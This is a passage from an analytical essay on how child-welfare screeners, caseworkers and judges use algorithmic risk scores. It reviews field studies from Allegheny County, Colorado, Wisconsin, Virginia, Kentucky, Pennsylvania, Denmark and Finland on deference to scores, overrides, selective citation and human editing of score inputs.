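In Allegheny County, supervisors agreed to investigate 61 per cent of flagged reports between December 2016 and November 2018. The county calls this share the "concurrence rate". According to its Department of Human Services, managers had chosen defaults that could be overridden, which they called "nudges", because they were concerned that the score would otherwise have too much power. They later found that the nudges had increased agreement only minimally, and began to consider stronger measures.

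A concurrence rate is a poor measure of how well supervisors apply the law. Suppose 70 of 100 high-scoring reports meet the legal standard for an investigation. A supervisor who judged every report correctly would have a rate of 70 per cent. If managers expected 85 per cent, that supervisor would have to investigate 15 more families without proper grounds. Another supervisor could also reach 70 per cent by investigating 50 reports that met the standard and 20 that did not. Allegheny's 61 per cent could therefore have been too low, too high or about right, depending on how many of the flagged reports met the standard.

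When the county looked at why supervisors overrode the protocol, it found that many of the reports concerned older children, and that the allegations did not feel like abuse or neglect to screening staff. Managers replied that hospital records showed these children were at higher risk of serious injury. Among children with the top score, 0.65 per cent had a hospital visit or admission for self-inflicted injury or suicide, about 21 times the rate of 0.03 per cent among those with the lowest score.

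The score had evidently detected a real danger. But a teenager's risk of self-harm is not evidence that a parent has neglected them, and more than 99 per cent of top-scoring children had no such hospital record. The county also considered directing these young people to services outside the child-protection system. It could then respond to the forecast without treating the report as if it met the test for an investigation, whereas a higher concurrence rate would mean investigating more of their families.

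The consultants who evaluated the tool's introduction recommended benchmarks to promote its use in decisions. Managers could apply such a benchmark without requiring staff to agree with the score, by checking only that they generated it and looked at it before deciding. But if the monthly meeting discusses only overrides, staff will reasonably conclude that using the tool means agreeing with it.

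Paying contractors out of savings creates a different incentive. Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people, began using an AI programme called WISeR on 1 January 2026. According to The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article by Reuben Steiger, WISeR screens certain services that doctors order in six states, before treatment or before payment. Its contractors are paid from the savings their denials produce.

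Suppose a contractor keeps 10 per cent of what Medicare saves. It earns $500 for refusing a $5,000 procedure and nothing for approving it. It keeps the $500 even if the patient needed the procedure, unless the contract takes the money back after a successful appeal. An agreement target pushes staff towards the score whatever it recommends, but a contractor paid from savings has reason to accept a computer's advice to refuse and question its advice to approve. Steiger opposes such systems and gives no figures on WISeR's denials, so the article shows that contractors have a motive for wrongful refusals, but not that they have acted on it. Medicare could test for this by checking a random sample of approvals and refusals against its coverage rules.

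### Time pressure and blame

Lack of time can lead staff to follow a score or disregard it, depending on which takes less work. One Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues that staff usually follow the tool's recommendation more "if you're in a hurry". By then the score is already on the screen, and thinking further about the case takes time.

In late 2017, however, the same office had too few staff and too many calls, and screeners began sorting reports by how serious they sounded before running the tool. Some reports in the least serious pile later received high scores, sometimes a week or two after the call. Managers found the problem largely by luck. They provided extra support and started tracking how long each step took. This monitoring was sensible because it dealt with reports nobody had properly considered and did not require anyone to agree with the score.

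Supervisors usually risk less blame by following a high score than by overriding it. If a supervisor overrides the score and the child is later hurt, the file contains the warning, the override and the supervisor's written reasons. If the supervisor follows the score and the family goes through a pointless investigation, the file shows that the supervisor complied with the protocol. The family bears most of the harm, and few people outside the agency will hear about it. Kentucky's bail judges had a similar reason to follow lenient recommendations.

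Caseworkers in Allegheny put some pressure on supervisors in the opposite direction. They complained to one supervisor about investigations that the supervisor had approved only because of the protocol. The supervisor could not easily explain these decisions, because caseworkers don't see the score. While the researchers were watching, this supervisor dismissed a report with a middling score of 13, partly to avoid burdening caseworkers. Caseworkers' workload is not part of the test for neglect, so a supervisor who resists the score can still depart from the standard.

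### Changing the inputs

Staff who cannot change a result may change the information that produces it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes this at a private agency that provides child welfare services for the state of Wisconsin. Over two years, Saxena observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff members.

The agency uses the 104-item Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) assessment. Its designers meant it to help people discuss a child's needs and plan care. An algorithm now uses the answers to set the mental health services a child receives, the level of foster home the child needs and how much the state pays the foster parents. Staff repeat the assessment every six months. If a child is doing better, their measured needs fall, which lowers the payment. One supervisor complained that foster parents who worked hard to help a child could end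 up with half the rate of those who made no effort.

Caseworkers responded by editing the scores. One staff member described a child who had a severe mental health crisis every holiday season, when a foster parent had to leave work to care for the child full-time. The assessment covers only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the scores in advance. Others exaggerated a child's needs because the basic payment was too low or they feared that the foster parents would give up and the child would have to move again. Experienced staff taught new colleagues how to do this without attracting attention.

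Some of the pressure came from foster parents. A supervisor said that those who had received $1,500 for a previous child would demand the same for the next one, whatever that child needed. The false entry for the child with seasonal crises brought the payment closer to the child's needs, but when foster parents insisted on their usual rate, the payment reflected their bargaining power. In both cases the score is higher than the child's recent behaviour justifies, so a manager who sees only the data cannot tell them apart.

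Shortages also distorted the scores. When the algorithm recommended a residential centre but none had a place, staff changed the answers until it recommended a group home or foster home with a vacancy. The record would then show that the child needed whatever was available, so anyone who later used those records to plan services or train a predictive model would underestimate the need for residential care.

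The agency had fewer problems with a tool it had developed itself, which tracks a child's progress in seven areas, including relationships and the ability to cope with distress. Staff score these areas together in meetings, and a decline leads to a consultation with a clinical supervisor. Most interviewees liked the tool. The agency had invested heavily in training and supervision to support it, which probably explains part of its success. Staff also had less reason to falsify scores, because a lower score led to a consultation rather than a smaller payment.

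### The managers' case

Managers have good reasons to control overrides, because otherwise the response to a report can depend on who answers the phone. According to Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), the county introduced its protocols to "regularize and standardize" most decisions on the highest- and lowest-scoring reports. The investigation rate in the highest-scoring group rose from 51 per cent before the county had any tool to 82 per cent afterwards, though the evaluators could not separate the protocol's effect from those of other policy changes and the pandemic. Some staff welcomed the tool. One told Kawakami and colleagues that decisions had become a little more consistent, and another said the score could help counter personal bias about, for instance, a dirty house.

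Unchecked discretion can also be unfair. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that Virginia judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score. The judges did not have to explain why they ignored a recommendation for alternative punishment. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) suggests requiring officials to document overrides as one possible response if warnings about a prediction lead them to override it in a biased way. Documentation can protect families as well as managers. In Ohio's child-welfare software, a worker who uses a policy override to raise a family's risk level to "Intensive" must select a reason and describe it in writing, according to Ohio SACWIS's *Policy Override (family assessment) screen*. A supervisor can then check whether the reason was proper.

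These arguments justify recording reasons and looking for patterns in them, but not examining only the overrides, because a prejudiced official can also agree selectively, by accepting high scores for one group and questioning them for another. A fair review would sample both overrides and agreements and check whether each decision met the legal standard. The arguments also don't justify treating agreement with the score as consistency in applying the law, because supervisors can all follow a score that measures the wrong thing.

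Managers may also want to change the criteria their staff apply. Allegheny's Department of Human Services wrote in 2019 that it was trying to move its staff from an "allegation-only focus" towards a greater understanding of latent risk, meaning danger that the current report does not reveal. The law may allow this, since it gives the county considerable discretion over these reports. If the county openly adopted long-term risk as a criterion and explained how to weigh it, supervisors who gave it that weight would be following policy. But even staff who were willing to consider long-term risk told Kawakami and colleagues that they did not know how they were supposed to combine a two-year forecast with a child's immediate safety. A supervisor handling a trivial allegation with a score of 18 had to guess how many overrides the analytics team would tolerate.

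## What happens when officials use scores in real cases

Defaults, paperwork and fear of blame give officials reasons to follow a score, but field studies show that many don't. Some officials defer to the score, some adjust for what it leaves out, and some disregard it. Others mention it only when it supports the decision they want to make.

None of these responses shows by itself whether the score has displaced the standard. A supervisor who follows a high score may have learned something true about a child's risk, and a judge who ignores one may be acting on prejudice rather than the law.

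### Why results rarely reveal the criteria

Agencies record what officials decided and sometimes what happened afterwards, but they seldom record how much weight officials gave each consideration. Two offices that apply different tests can produce the same figures.

Suppose two invented hotline offices each receive the same 1,000 reports.

| Type of report | Reports | Children who will come to harm unless someone investigates |
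|---|---|---|
| Serious allegation, high score | 200 | 60 |
| Serious allegation, low score | 200 | 20 |
| Minor allegation, high score | 200 | 20 |
| Minor allegation, low score | 400 | 8 |

One office applies the law and investigates every serious allegation, while the other investigates every family with a high score. Each investigates 400 reports and reaches 80 of the 108 children in danger, so their investigation rates and later injuries are the same. But the office that uses the score has dismissed 200 serious allegations and investigated 200 families over minor ones. A researcher could discover this only by recording what each caller alleged and looking at the two middle rows.

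A smaller racial gap in investigation rates doesn't show that officials are applying the law either, though it may be good in itself. An office could investigate Black and white families at almost the same rate by tossing a coin for every case, or remove the gap among high-scoring families by investigating all of them, without applying the law.

Random assignment can show that a score changed officials' decisions, but not whether it improved their estimates of risk or changed how much weight they gave to risk. Green and Chen tried to tell these two explanations apart.

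### Adjusting for what the score leaves out

The strongest field evidence comes from a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) followed 4,681 children reported to child protection between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that, like Allegheny's, predicted foster placement within two years. The score was based on past records and excluded the new allegation. Teams didn't have to consult it, but they wrote it down in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available.

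The researchers measured harm with hospital records, which avoids judging the tool by the agency's own later decisions. Their index combined six kinds of hospital visit that doctors and researchers associate with maltreatment. It was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had access to the score (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21 per cent, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13 (p = 0.068).

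These results are encouraging but tentative. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the method of combining them. All six became less common, but no single decline was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

The teams investigated about 30 per cent of reports whether or not they could see the score. They did not investigate high-scoring families more often when they could see it, and a family's chance of an investigation barely depended on its score in either case. If predicted foster placement had displaced the legal test, high-scoring families should have faced more investigations, so this is good evidence against the simplest form of displacement.

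The teams chose different families to investigate when the score was available. Among children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the score, although this result was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Investigators, who did not see the score themselves, found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the teams had it, compared with 6 per cent when the teams did not. The teams seem to have become better at recognising danger, even though they weren't following the score.

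Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more time for what the score omitted. They tested this by searching the teams' discussion notes for certain words. When the score was available, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time. The reductions in harm also came almost entirely from complicated reports, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

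The words about time are hard to interpret because the list includes "prior" and "previous" as well as "new" and "current". More mentions of "prior" could mean that teams were giving family history more weight, while more mentions of "new" could mean that they were paying more attention to the allegation. The notes therefore show that teams' attention shifted, but not which criterion they gave more weight.

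Better estimates of danger most likely explain the trial's results. But a child can be in danger even when the report about them doesn't meet the statutory definition of abuse or neglect, so fewer injuries don't prove that teams applied the definition correctly.

Several features of the trial made it easier for workers to keep to the legal test. The team heard the full allegation before anyone opened the score. Workers faced no penalty for ignoring the score, and there was no default decision. They had learned in training that a long family history doesn't justify an investigation if the new allegation is not abuse or neglect under state law.

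Requiring teams to investigate high-scoring children might have added little. Among children with the top score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams had no score, but only 0.1 when they did. Workers who could disagree with the score had apparently already found many of the children the rule would have caught.

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran a trial of a similar tool in another agency. Grimon and Mills, citing a 2022 version of that study, report that team discussions became slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat. However, the researchers assigned the score to teams by the day, so a family reported twice could move from one group to the other. The pandemic also disrupted the trial, which could not reliably detect effects on children and so neither confirms nor contradicts the hospital results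 from Colorado. The change in investigation rates could reflect new criteria or new estimates of risk.

Workers in Allegheny County adjusted for the score too. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared screening decisions from August 2016 to July 2018 with a hypothetical policy of always following the tool. The investigation rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than for white children under that policy, compared with 9 points higher in the workers' actual decisions.

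The researchers also watched and interviewed staff, who assessed each report as a whole and tried to correct for the tool's limitations. The tool was better than the workers at predicting the outcomes its developers had chosen, but the workers were pursuing different outcomes. This suggests the score had not replaced their criteria. The interviews support that conclusion better than the racial gap does, because almost any departure from the tool, even a random one, could have narrowed the gap. The county also never used the policy that Cheng and colleagues chose for comparison. The improvement was much smaller when measured against the workers' earlier decisions, made without a tool.

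Virginia introduced a risk tool for felony sentencing in 2002. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but that judges were systematically lenient toward young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that judges departed from the tool's recommendations in ways that suggest they had other objectives.

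These judges did not rely on the score alone, whether because they doubted it or because they thought young people less to blame. But their leniency was only partial. According to a report on the research in The Washington Informer, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated after Virginia adopted the tool, and their sentences grew 12 per cent longer relative to those of older defendants. Youth evidently protected defendants less than before. Displacement could explain this, but so could judges having previously underestimated how often young people reoffend.

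Some judges may have changed the weight they gave to youth without knowing it. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29 per cent of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with the tool. A judge might take six months off a sentence because the defendant is 19, then add six months because of a high score, not realising that the score is high largely because of the defendant's age. The two adjustments cancel out, although the judge believes that youth has reduced the sentence.

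Letting officials depart from a score does not always protect the legal test either. The same Virginia judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than other defendants with the same score, so their discretion allowed an improper consideration, as well as a defensible one, to affect sentences.

### Deferring to defaults and recommendations

Officials deferred more clearly where an agency or a tool told them what to do. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers 79,725 reports made to Allegheny County before and after it introduced its tool in August 2016. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan lead the research programme that develops such tools. Before the tool, reports about Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. Afterwards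 the gap was 3.3 points smaller.

The improvement was greatest among reports with scores of 18 to 20, most of which the county's protocol sent to investigation by default. The gap for these reports fell by 6 points, or about 65 per cent, and stayed lower, while the overall gap fell sharply at first and then widened again. The tool raised investigation rates mainly for these high-scoring reports. In Colorado, where teams saw a similar score but had no default, investigation rates for high-scoring families did not rise. The counties differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that Allegheny's staff responded more to the default than to the score.

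The default may have reduced a racial gap in investigations. Before it was introduced, reports about Black children were about 6 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than other reports with the same score and similar allegations, even though race is not part of the test for neglect. The default made the prediction decisive in more cases, which left less room for whatever had caused that gap. Families may be better off as a result, but predicting a child's removal is still not the same as applying the test for neglect.

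To judge whether decisions improved, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted missed cases, in which the county dismissed a report and a child went into foster care within six months. Missed cases fell by 22 per cent for white families and 11 per cent for Black families. This measure favours the tool because foster placement is close to what the tool predicts.

A more useful measure is how often the county investigated a family and substantiated nothing. After the county introduced the tool, this fell from 21.7 to 17.8 per cent of reports about white children and from 24.8 to 20.2 per cent of reports about Black children. Investigators don't see the score, and they decide whether an allegation is true, which is much closer to the legal question than foster placement is. A general trend probably doesn't explain the fall, because the figure rose over the same period among abuse reports, which the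 county must always investigate. This is some of the best evidence against the fear that deferring to a score fills an agency's caseload with baseless investigations, though comparing two periods can't rule out the effects of other changes in the county.

Albright's study of Kentucky bail judges is a cleaner test of why officials defer, because explicit recommendations changed the judges' decisions without changing the predicted risk. If Albright is right that a recommendation protects judges from blame, it did change the criteria they applied, but perhaps for the better, since a judge's exposure to criticism is not part of the test for bail. A judge who had been detaining people partly to protect their own reputation would apply the law more faithfully with less fear of criticism. A recommendation to detain could have the opposite effect, by protecting a judge from blame for detaining someone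 when the case for detention is weak.

Pruss (2023), citing Albright's earlier work, writes in *Ghosting the Machine* that Kentucky's judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The tool widened racial disparities in release and did not increase releases overall. Cheng and colleagues contrast this with Allegheny, where workers' discretion narrowed racial disparities. Human discretion can therefore help or harm the same group, depending on the people and the office.

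Staff may also read a recommendation into a score when managers did not intend one. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western United States that displays each child-protection score with a colour, from green for very low risk to red for very high. The county deliberately did not tell staff how to respond to each colour. The researchers compared reports just below and just above each colour boundary, which have almost the same predicted risk but different colours.

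When the colour changed from orange to red, teams were more likely to investigate and to choose the formal track, which can put a parent on a state register. A real difference in danger can't explain this jump, because a change of colour is not a fact about the family. But the evidence is thin, because teams were less likely to investigate on the riskier side of the boundary between very low and low risk, and the researchers found no effect at most of the other boundaries.

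### Disregarding the score

Haim and Vaithianathan found little sign that teams deferred to the score, apart from the possible effect of the colour red. The county could display the score only in morning meetings, so the researchers used afternoon meetings as a comparison. They had about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, but their main regressions use only 6,845. In the regression with the most controls, teams that used the tool investigated low-risk reports about 9 percentage points less often, but did not investigate high-risk reports more often. The effects were strongest in the early months and then faded, even though teams consulted the tool more over time.

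There are several reasons to read the paper cautiously. Its methods section describes a comparison of morning and afternoon meetings before and after the tool arrived, but according to its discussion, unreliable timestamps made this impossible. One passage attributes the results to more investigations of low-risk families, while the abstract and conclusions report fewer. In a simple comparison, teams investigated 46 per cent of reports when they used the tool and 39 per cent when they didn't, a difference in the opposite direction from the regression results. Vaithianathan also helped to develop tools of this kind.

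Even if the main result is right, it could have more than one explanation. Teams may have learned from the score to worry less about families with little history, which would be a change in their estimates of risk. The effect may then have faded because they had absorbed the lesson or because they had lost interest in the score. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could counter the fading by presuming that high-scoring reports need an investigation unless the team explains why not. Allegheny's experience suggests this would produce more deference to the score. But Haim and Vaithianathan also acknowledge that the score doesn't fully correspond to the legal standard, since it ignores the current allegation. A team that dismisses a high-scoring report may have read the allegation and applied the law, and a presumption would make that harder.

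Pennsylvania is the clearest case of officials disregarding a scoring tool. In July 2020 the state introduced a sentencing tool that adds up points for factors such as age and previous convictions. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had decided not to show judges the score. Instead, the sentencing form says "Additional Information" for defendants with a low or high risk of reconviction and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" is meant to prompt judges to order a background report before sentencing.

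Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 15 of them, from five counties, along with probation officers and commission staff. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall it ever affecting a decision to order a report. The commission's figures also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports. The judges who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk tools than most, which makes their indifference more convincing.

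Most of the judges who ignored the tool already had a settled habit of ordering background reports or not ordering them, and many found the reports unhelpful. Several didn't know where on the form to look. One couldn't believe that the county had such a tool and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview. Others objected that a report can take 60 days or more, during which a defendant accused of something minor might sit in jail. A general distrust of computers played little part in their decisions. About half worried that such tools ignore a person's humanity, but this was usually a secondary complaint, and some were enthusiastic about other such tools.

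The Pennsylvania case therefore gives no evidence that the tool changed judges' criteria or their estimates of risk. It is weak evidence that judges can resist a score, because the tool never showed them one. It does show that a tool can fail to influence officials when it advises them on a choice they don't want help with and few people have explained its purpose.

A tool can also lose influence. Virginia's judges appeared to use risk scores less over time, according to Stevenson and Doleac's working paper. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024), citing earlier research by Stevenson, reports that Kentucky judges' use of a pretrial tool rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when administrators' support waned. A study of a tool's first months could therefore overstate its lasting effect on the criteria officials use.

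An official who ignores a score keeps whatever criteria they had before, whether or not those followed the law.

### Citing the score selectively

Judges can refer to a risk score in every hearing without letting it decide any of them. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts in 2022 and 2023, and spent 50 hours observing bail hearings in one of those courts. The hearings typically lasted about five minutes, and most opened with the judge saying, "The decisions I make today are guided by a statistically validated risk assessment." When judges wanted to depart from the score, they usually said "despite the risk score" and commented briefly on the case.

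One judge, whom Esthappan calls Garcia, described a 62-year-old with a high score who was charged over a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. Garcia rejected the recommended strict conditions because the recommendation was based on a long criminal history. In another case, the defence cited a low score in asking for release, but Garcia ordered detention because the defendant had carried a gun with an extended magazine. In both cases, Garcia relied on the seriousness of the charge and considered the score a poor guide to it.

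Esthappan concludes that judges used scores selectively to legitimise punitive decisions. Judges told Esthappan they feared that a defendant they had released would hurt someone and end up in the news, but they described no comparable penalty for detaining someone who would have been harmless. A high score gives such a judge an apparently neutral reason for caution, while a low score is easier to disregard because few people will complain if the defendant stays in jail.

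The interviews better support the claim that judges use scores selectively than the claim that they do so mainly to be harsh. Garcia dismissed a high score to be more lenient. Another judge admitted citing low scores to justify release when a victim wanted the defendant locked up. Esthappan acknowledges that the study did not systematically measure effects on release decisions, so it can't show how often judges used scores to be lenient or harsh.

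A judge who decides on proper grounds and then cites a score selectively has not displaced the criteria. The score changes only the explanation, not the criteria or the estimate of risk. But the explanation matters to a defendant who wants to appeal. If a judge detains someone because of a gun but cites the score, the defence may spend its effort disputing the score. If the judge's real reason is fear of criticism in the local newspaper, citing the score hides a ground that the law does not allow.

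The same judge may cite a score for show in one hearing and depend on it in the next. One judge told Esthappan that the score was most useful when there was no time to read the file. A judge in that situation defers to the score, and the information in the file about the defendant's circumstances may have no effect on the decision.

Selective citation also makes surveys of judges harder to interpret. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79 per cent of judges said their decisions always or often matched the tool's recommendations. Some may have followed the recommendation, while others may have reached the same decision independently and cited the score afterwards.

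Esthappan recommends analysing courtroom transcripts to measure these effects. For each hearing, researchers could note the score, the decision and whether the judge mentioned the score. If judges who detained defendants usually mentioned high scores but rarely mentioned low ones, that would be strong evidence that they were using scores to justify harshness. To learn whether the score had also changed the judges' criteria, researchers would have to check transcripts from before the court adopted it to see whether facts such as a defendant's job or children had counted for more then.

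## What the system cannot see and what staff know about it

Child-protection workers in Colorado and Allegheny County seem to have adjusted for what their scores left out. To do that reliably, an official has to know what the score covers. Nobody screening a hotline report needs to follow the mathematics of a training algorithm, but they do need answers to six questions. The table answers them for a tool used in Douglas County, Colorado, as Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) describe it in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*

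| What an official needs to know | The Douglas County tool |
|---|---|
| What does the score predict? | The child's removal from home within two years |
| Which records does it use? | 460 predictors from child-welfare and public-benefits records |
| How old is the information? | The system calculates scores once a day, at the close of business, from past records |
| What does it never receive? | The new report, and parents' criminal records |
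| How often does a given score come true? | Courts and agencies remove 35 per cent of children who score 20, the maximum, and under 5 per cent of those who score below 9 |
| Which parts of the legal test does it leave out? | Whether the new allegation, if true, would be abuse or neglect |

A worker who knows how old the records are will realise that a parent's relapse last week, or recovery last month, cannot have affected the score unless an agency has already recorded it. The chance of removal is also easy to misjudge from the score. Only 35 of every 100 children who score 20, the maximum, are removed from home, although a 20 looks like near-certainty. The chance for a child who scores 12 must therefore be well below even, although 12 out of 20 looks like slightly more than even. The score is still informative, since a child who scores 20 is at least seven times as likely to be removed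 as one who scores below 9.

### What Douglas County's teams believed about the tool

Eiermann and colleagues studied recordings made soon after the tool arrived, during the trial that Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran in the county. They transcribed 41 team meetings about 207 referrals, some of which the county had randomly assigned to teams that could see the score. Each team read the family's history, then the new report, and discussed whether to investigate. Teams with access to the score opened it only after that discussion.

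Every worker had attended a three-hour training session that covered the tool's main limits. Trainers explained that the score was based on past child-welfare and benefits records, not on the new report, and did not require any particular decision. But some workers admitted that they hadn't read the training materials, didn't know which records the tool used or didn't understand what the scores meant. They discussed only the number from 1 to 20, although the screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score. Several found middling scores useless, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number".

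Workers looked for faults in the tool only when its score didn't match their team's decision. When it did, they remarked that the score made sense and went on to the next referral. One team dismissed a report despite a score of 19 because the concerns about the parents' drug or alcohol use were old and the agency had already investigated them. Another thought a score was too high because it reflected allegations against a biological parent, while the child was staying overnight with a step-parent. Workers also guessed that the tool gave too much weight to alcohol. They cared less about whether a parent drank than about whether, for example, the parent drove the child while drunk.

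Many of these criticisms were sound, but workers raised them only against scores they disagreed with. The tool leaves the new report out of every score, including those that support the team's decision. Agreement between the team and the tool can also be weaker evidence than it looks, because both draw on the family's child-welfare history. If a team decides to investigate because of eleven old reports, and those reports also raise the score to 18, the score does not independently confirm the decision.

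Some workers wrongly believed that the tool used parents' criminal records. The mistake was easy to make because the teams could see court records themselves and some other counties' tools do include such data. One worker expected a high score because a parent had been in trouble with the law. Another thought a family's score was low because its history contained only one drink-driving charge. The tool had not counted that charge, though the worker was right that the score could not reflect the family's recent troubles after a divorce.

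A mistake like this can mislead a team whether the score is low or high. Suppose a father has two recent convictions for assault and the child's score is 4. A team that thinks the tool has counted the convictions may find the 4 reassuring, when it should treat the convictions as evidence of danger beyond what the score reflects. If the score is 18, the same team may assume that the convictions, which it has already considered, explain the score, and never look in the child-welfare records for what produced it.

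A high score changed a team's decision in only two cases. One report alleged physical abuse but lacked important details, and the team had decided not to investigate. After seeing a score of 16, a worker returned to the child's lacerations. They might have come from scratching, but nobody could rule out abuse, and the team changed its mind. The other report alleged sexual abuse. The team had dismissed it because the child already had an open referral, but after seeing a score of 20 they asked the colleagues handling that referral to look into the new concerns as well. In both cases the score led workers to re-examine the allegation, so they based their new decision on reasons the law recognises.

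Across the referrals, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between the score and the decision, but the margin of error is wide. By a rough calculation from their figures, the odds of an investigation could still be three times as high for a child who scores 20 as for a child who scores 1. The full trial, which compared teams with and without the score, suggested that teams with the score investigated slightly more high-risk children.

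The transcripts show that workers kept to their own assessments, but not that they did so because they knew the tool's limits. They had reached a view before they opened the score, and people often defend a view they have just shared with colleagues. Workers explained away scores they disagreed with whether their beliefs about the tool were true or false. The recordings also come from one county in the tool's early months, and the workers knew that researchers would be watching.

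### Allegheny's miscalculated scores

In Allegheny County, staff made up for some faulty scores, apparently without knowing about the fault. During the screening tool's first 17 months, some of its database searches wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier referrals could appear to have none. Most scores were still close to correct. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen.

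The county investigated almost 60 per cent of the reports that had a displayed score of 11 to 15 but should have scored higher, compared with only about 30 per cent of the other reports in that range. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because the county accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, but only 15 per cent of the others. Screeners had evidently noticed signs of danger that the displayed score did not reflect.

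The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. The county investigated 66 per cent of all reports that carried the high-risk flag, but 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalysed the data in a longer paper with the same main title, but had only 41 wrongly flagged reports, so chance alone could easily produce a nine-point gap. They also found hints of automation bias. The county investigated wrongly flagged reports more often than similar reports without a flag, and those investigations led to services less often. Screeners may therefore have been better at spotting danger that the score had missed than at dismissing a false alarm, which required a supervisor's approval.

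The fault did not affect families at random, and nobody has been able to reproduce it. Families whose scores were too low may have been in more danger than other families with the same correct score. That would help explain why the county investigated them so often, but screeners would still have had to learn about the danger from something other than the displayed score.

They could do so by listening to the caller's account and by opening the original records, which were correct even when the tool's copy was not. Many had learned the job before the tool existed and were used to reading those records themselves. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would do as well. If they wouldn't, an agency could gradually lose this protection as experienced people left, even if the tool and its rules stayed the same.

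Even a correctly calculated score covers only part of the decision, so De-Arteaga and colleagues warn against treating agreement with a score as a measure of trust in it. A screener can believe the forecast and still have good grounds to dismiss the report.

### Knowledge that is not in the records

Experienced staff can find it hard to list everything a system lacks. Denmark's national employment agency has a tool that predicts which newly unemployed people are likely to stay out of work for a long time. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) found that job-centre caseworkers struggled to understand the prediction and were unsure what use it was.

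The researchers also held a workshop where caseworkers voted on which decisions an algorithm could make or advise on. Twenty-three voted on the decision to request someone's medical records. Nine would have let an algorithm make it, and the other 14 wanted its advice. But the decision looked harder once caseworkers described real cases. One person may have lost a job after quarrelling with the boss, which makes medical records irrelevant, while another may be leaving a psychiatric hospital without a final diagnosis. Some people take the request as a sign of distrust and become harder to help, so a good caseworker may wait. An agency that asks its staff in general terms what a tool leaves out will probably get an incomplete list.

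Finnish child-welfare caseworkers tried out a tool that used children's and parents' health and social-care records to predict whether a child would need emergency placement or be taken into custody. It also listed the factors behind each prediction. The caseworkers regarded a high-risk label as a fact about the tool rather than the child, and as something they could discuss with the family. They pointed out that the tool could not detect whether a parent had stopped using drugs, or assess how well a particular child coped with trouble at home. Unlike some of the Allegheny staff whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed, they were under no pressure to follow the tool, which probably made it easier not to treat its labels as facts about the children.

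The Finnish tool could also show caseworkers too much. One caseworker was shown a mother's past health problems when the family had come in about the child's behaviour, and saw no reason to have that information. Another felt that reading clients' histories encouraged prejudice. Officials need to know which records a tool uses partly so that they can recognise when a score may reflect something they should not consider.

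### When context is noise or prejudice

The context that staff often cite when they override a score may be a hunch or a prejudice. The Douglas County teams generally trusted reports from health workers and police officers but repeatedly doubted what young children said. They also relied on common-sense ideas of how parents under strain ought to behave. These habits may reflect long experience, but they could also lead a team to disregard a frightened child or to judge families by the standards of the workers' own upbringing.

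Knowing a person's circumstances can also lead a well-meaning official to depart from the legal standard. One Danish caseworker registered a woman as on sick leave so that she could concentrate on treatment for cannabis use. Neither the drug use nor the treatment was in itself a legal ground for suspending her duties as a job seeker. The decision may have been humane and sensible, but even without a score, the caseworker had replaced the official test with a personal one.

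Bail hearings in a large mid-Atlantic US city provide the best evidence that overrides can make decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges. The judges saw a recommendation and scores for the risk of missing court and of a new arrest. They overrode the recommendation in 18 per cent of cases.

Judges are hard to compare with an algorithm because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues used the fact that the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their cases show roughly how often such defendants miss court or commit new offences that lead to arrest. The researchers used these cases to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had decided whom to release.

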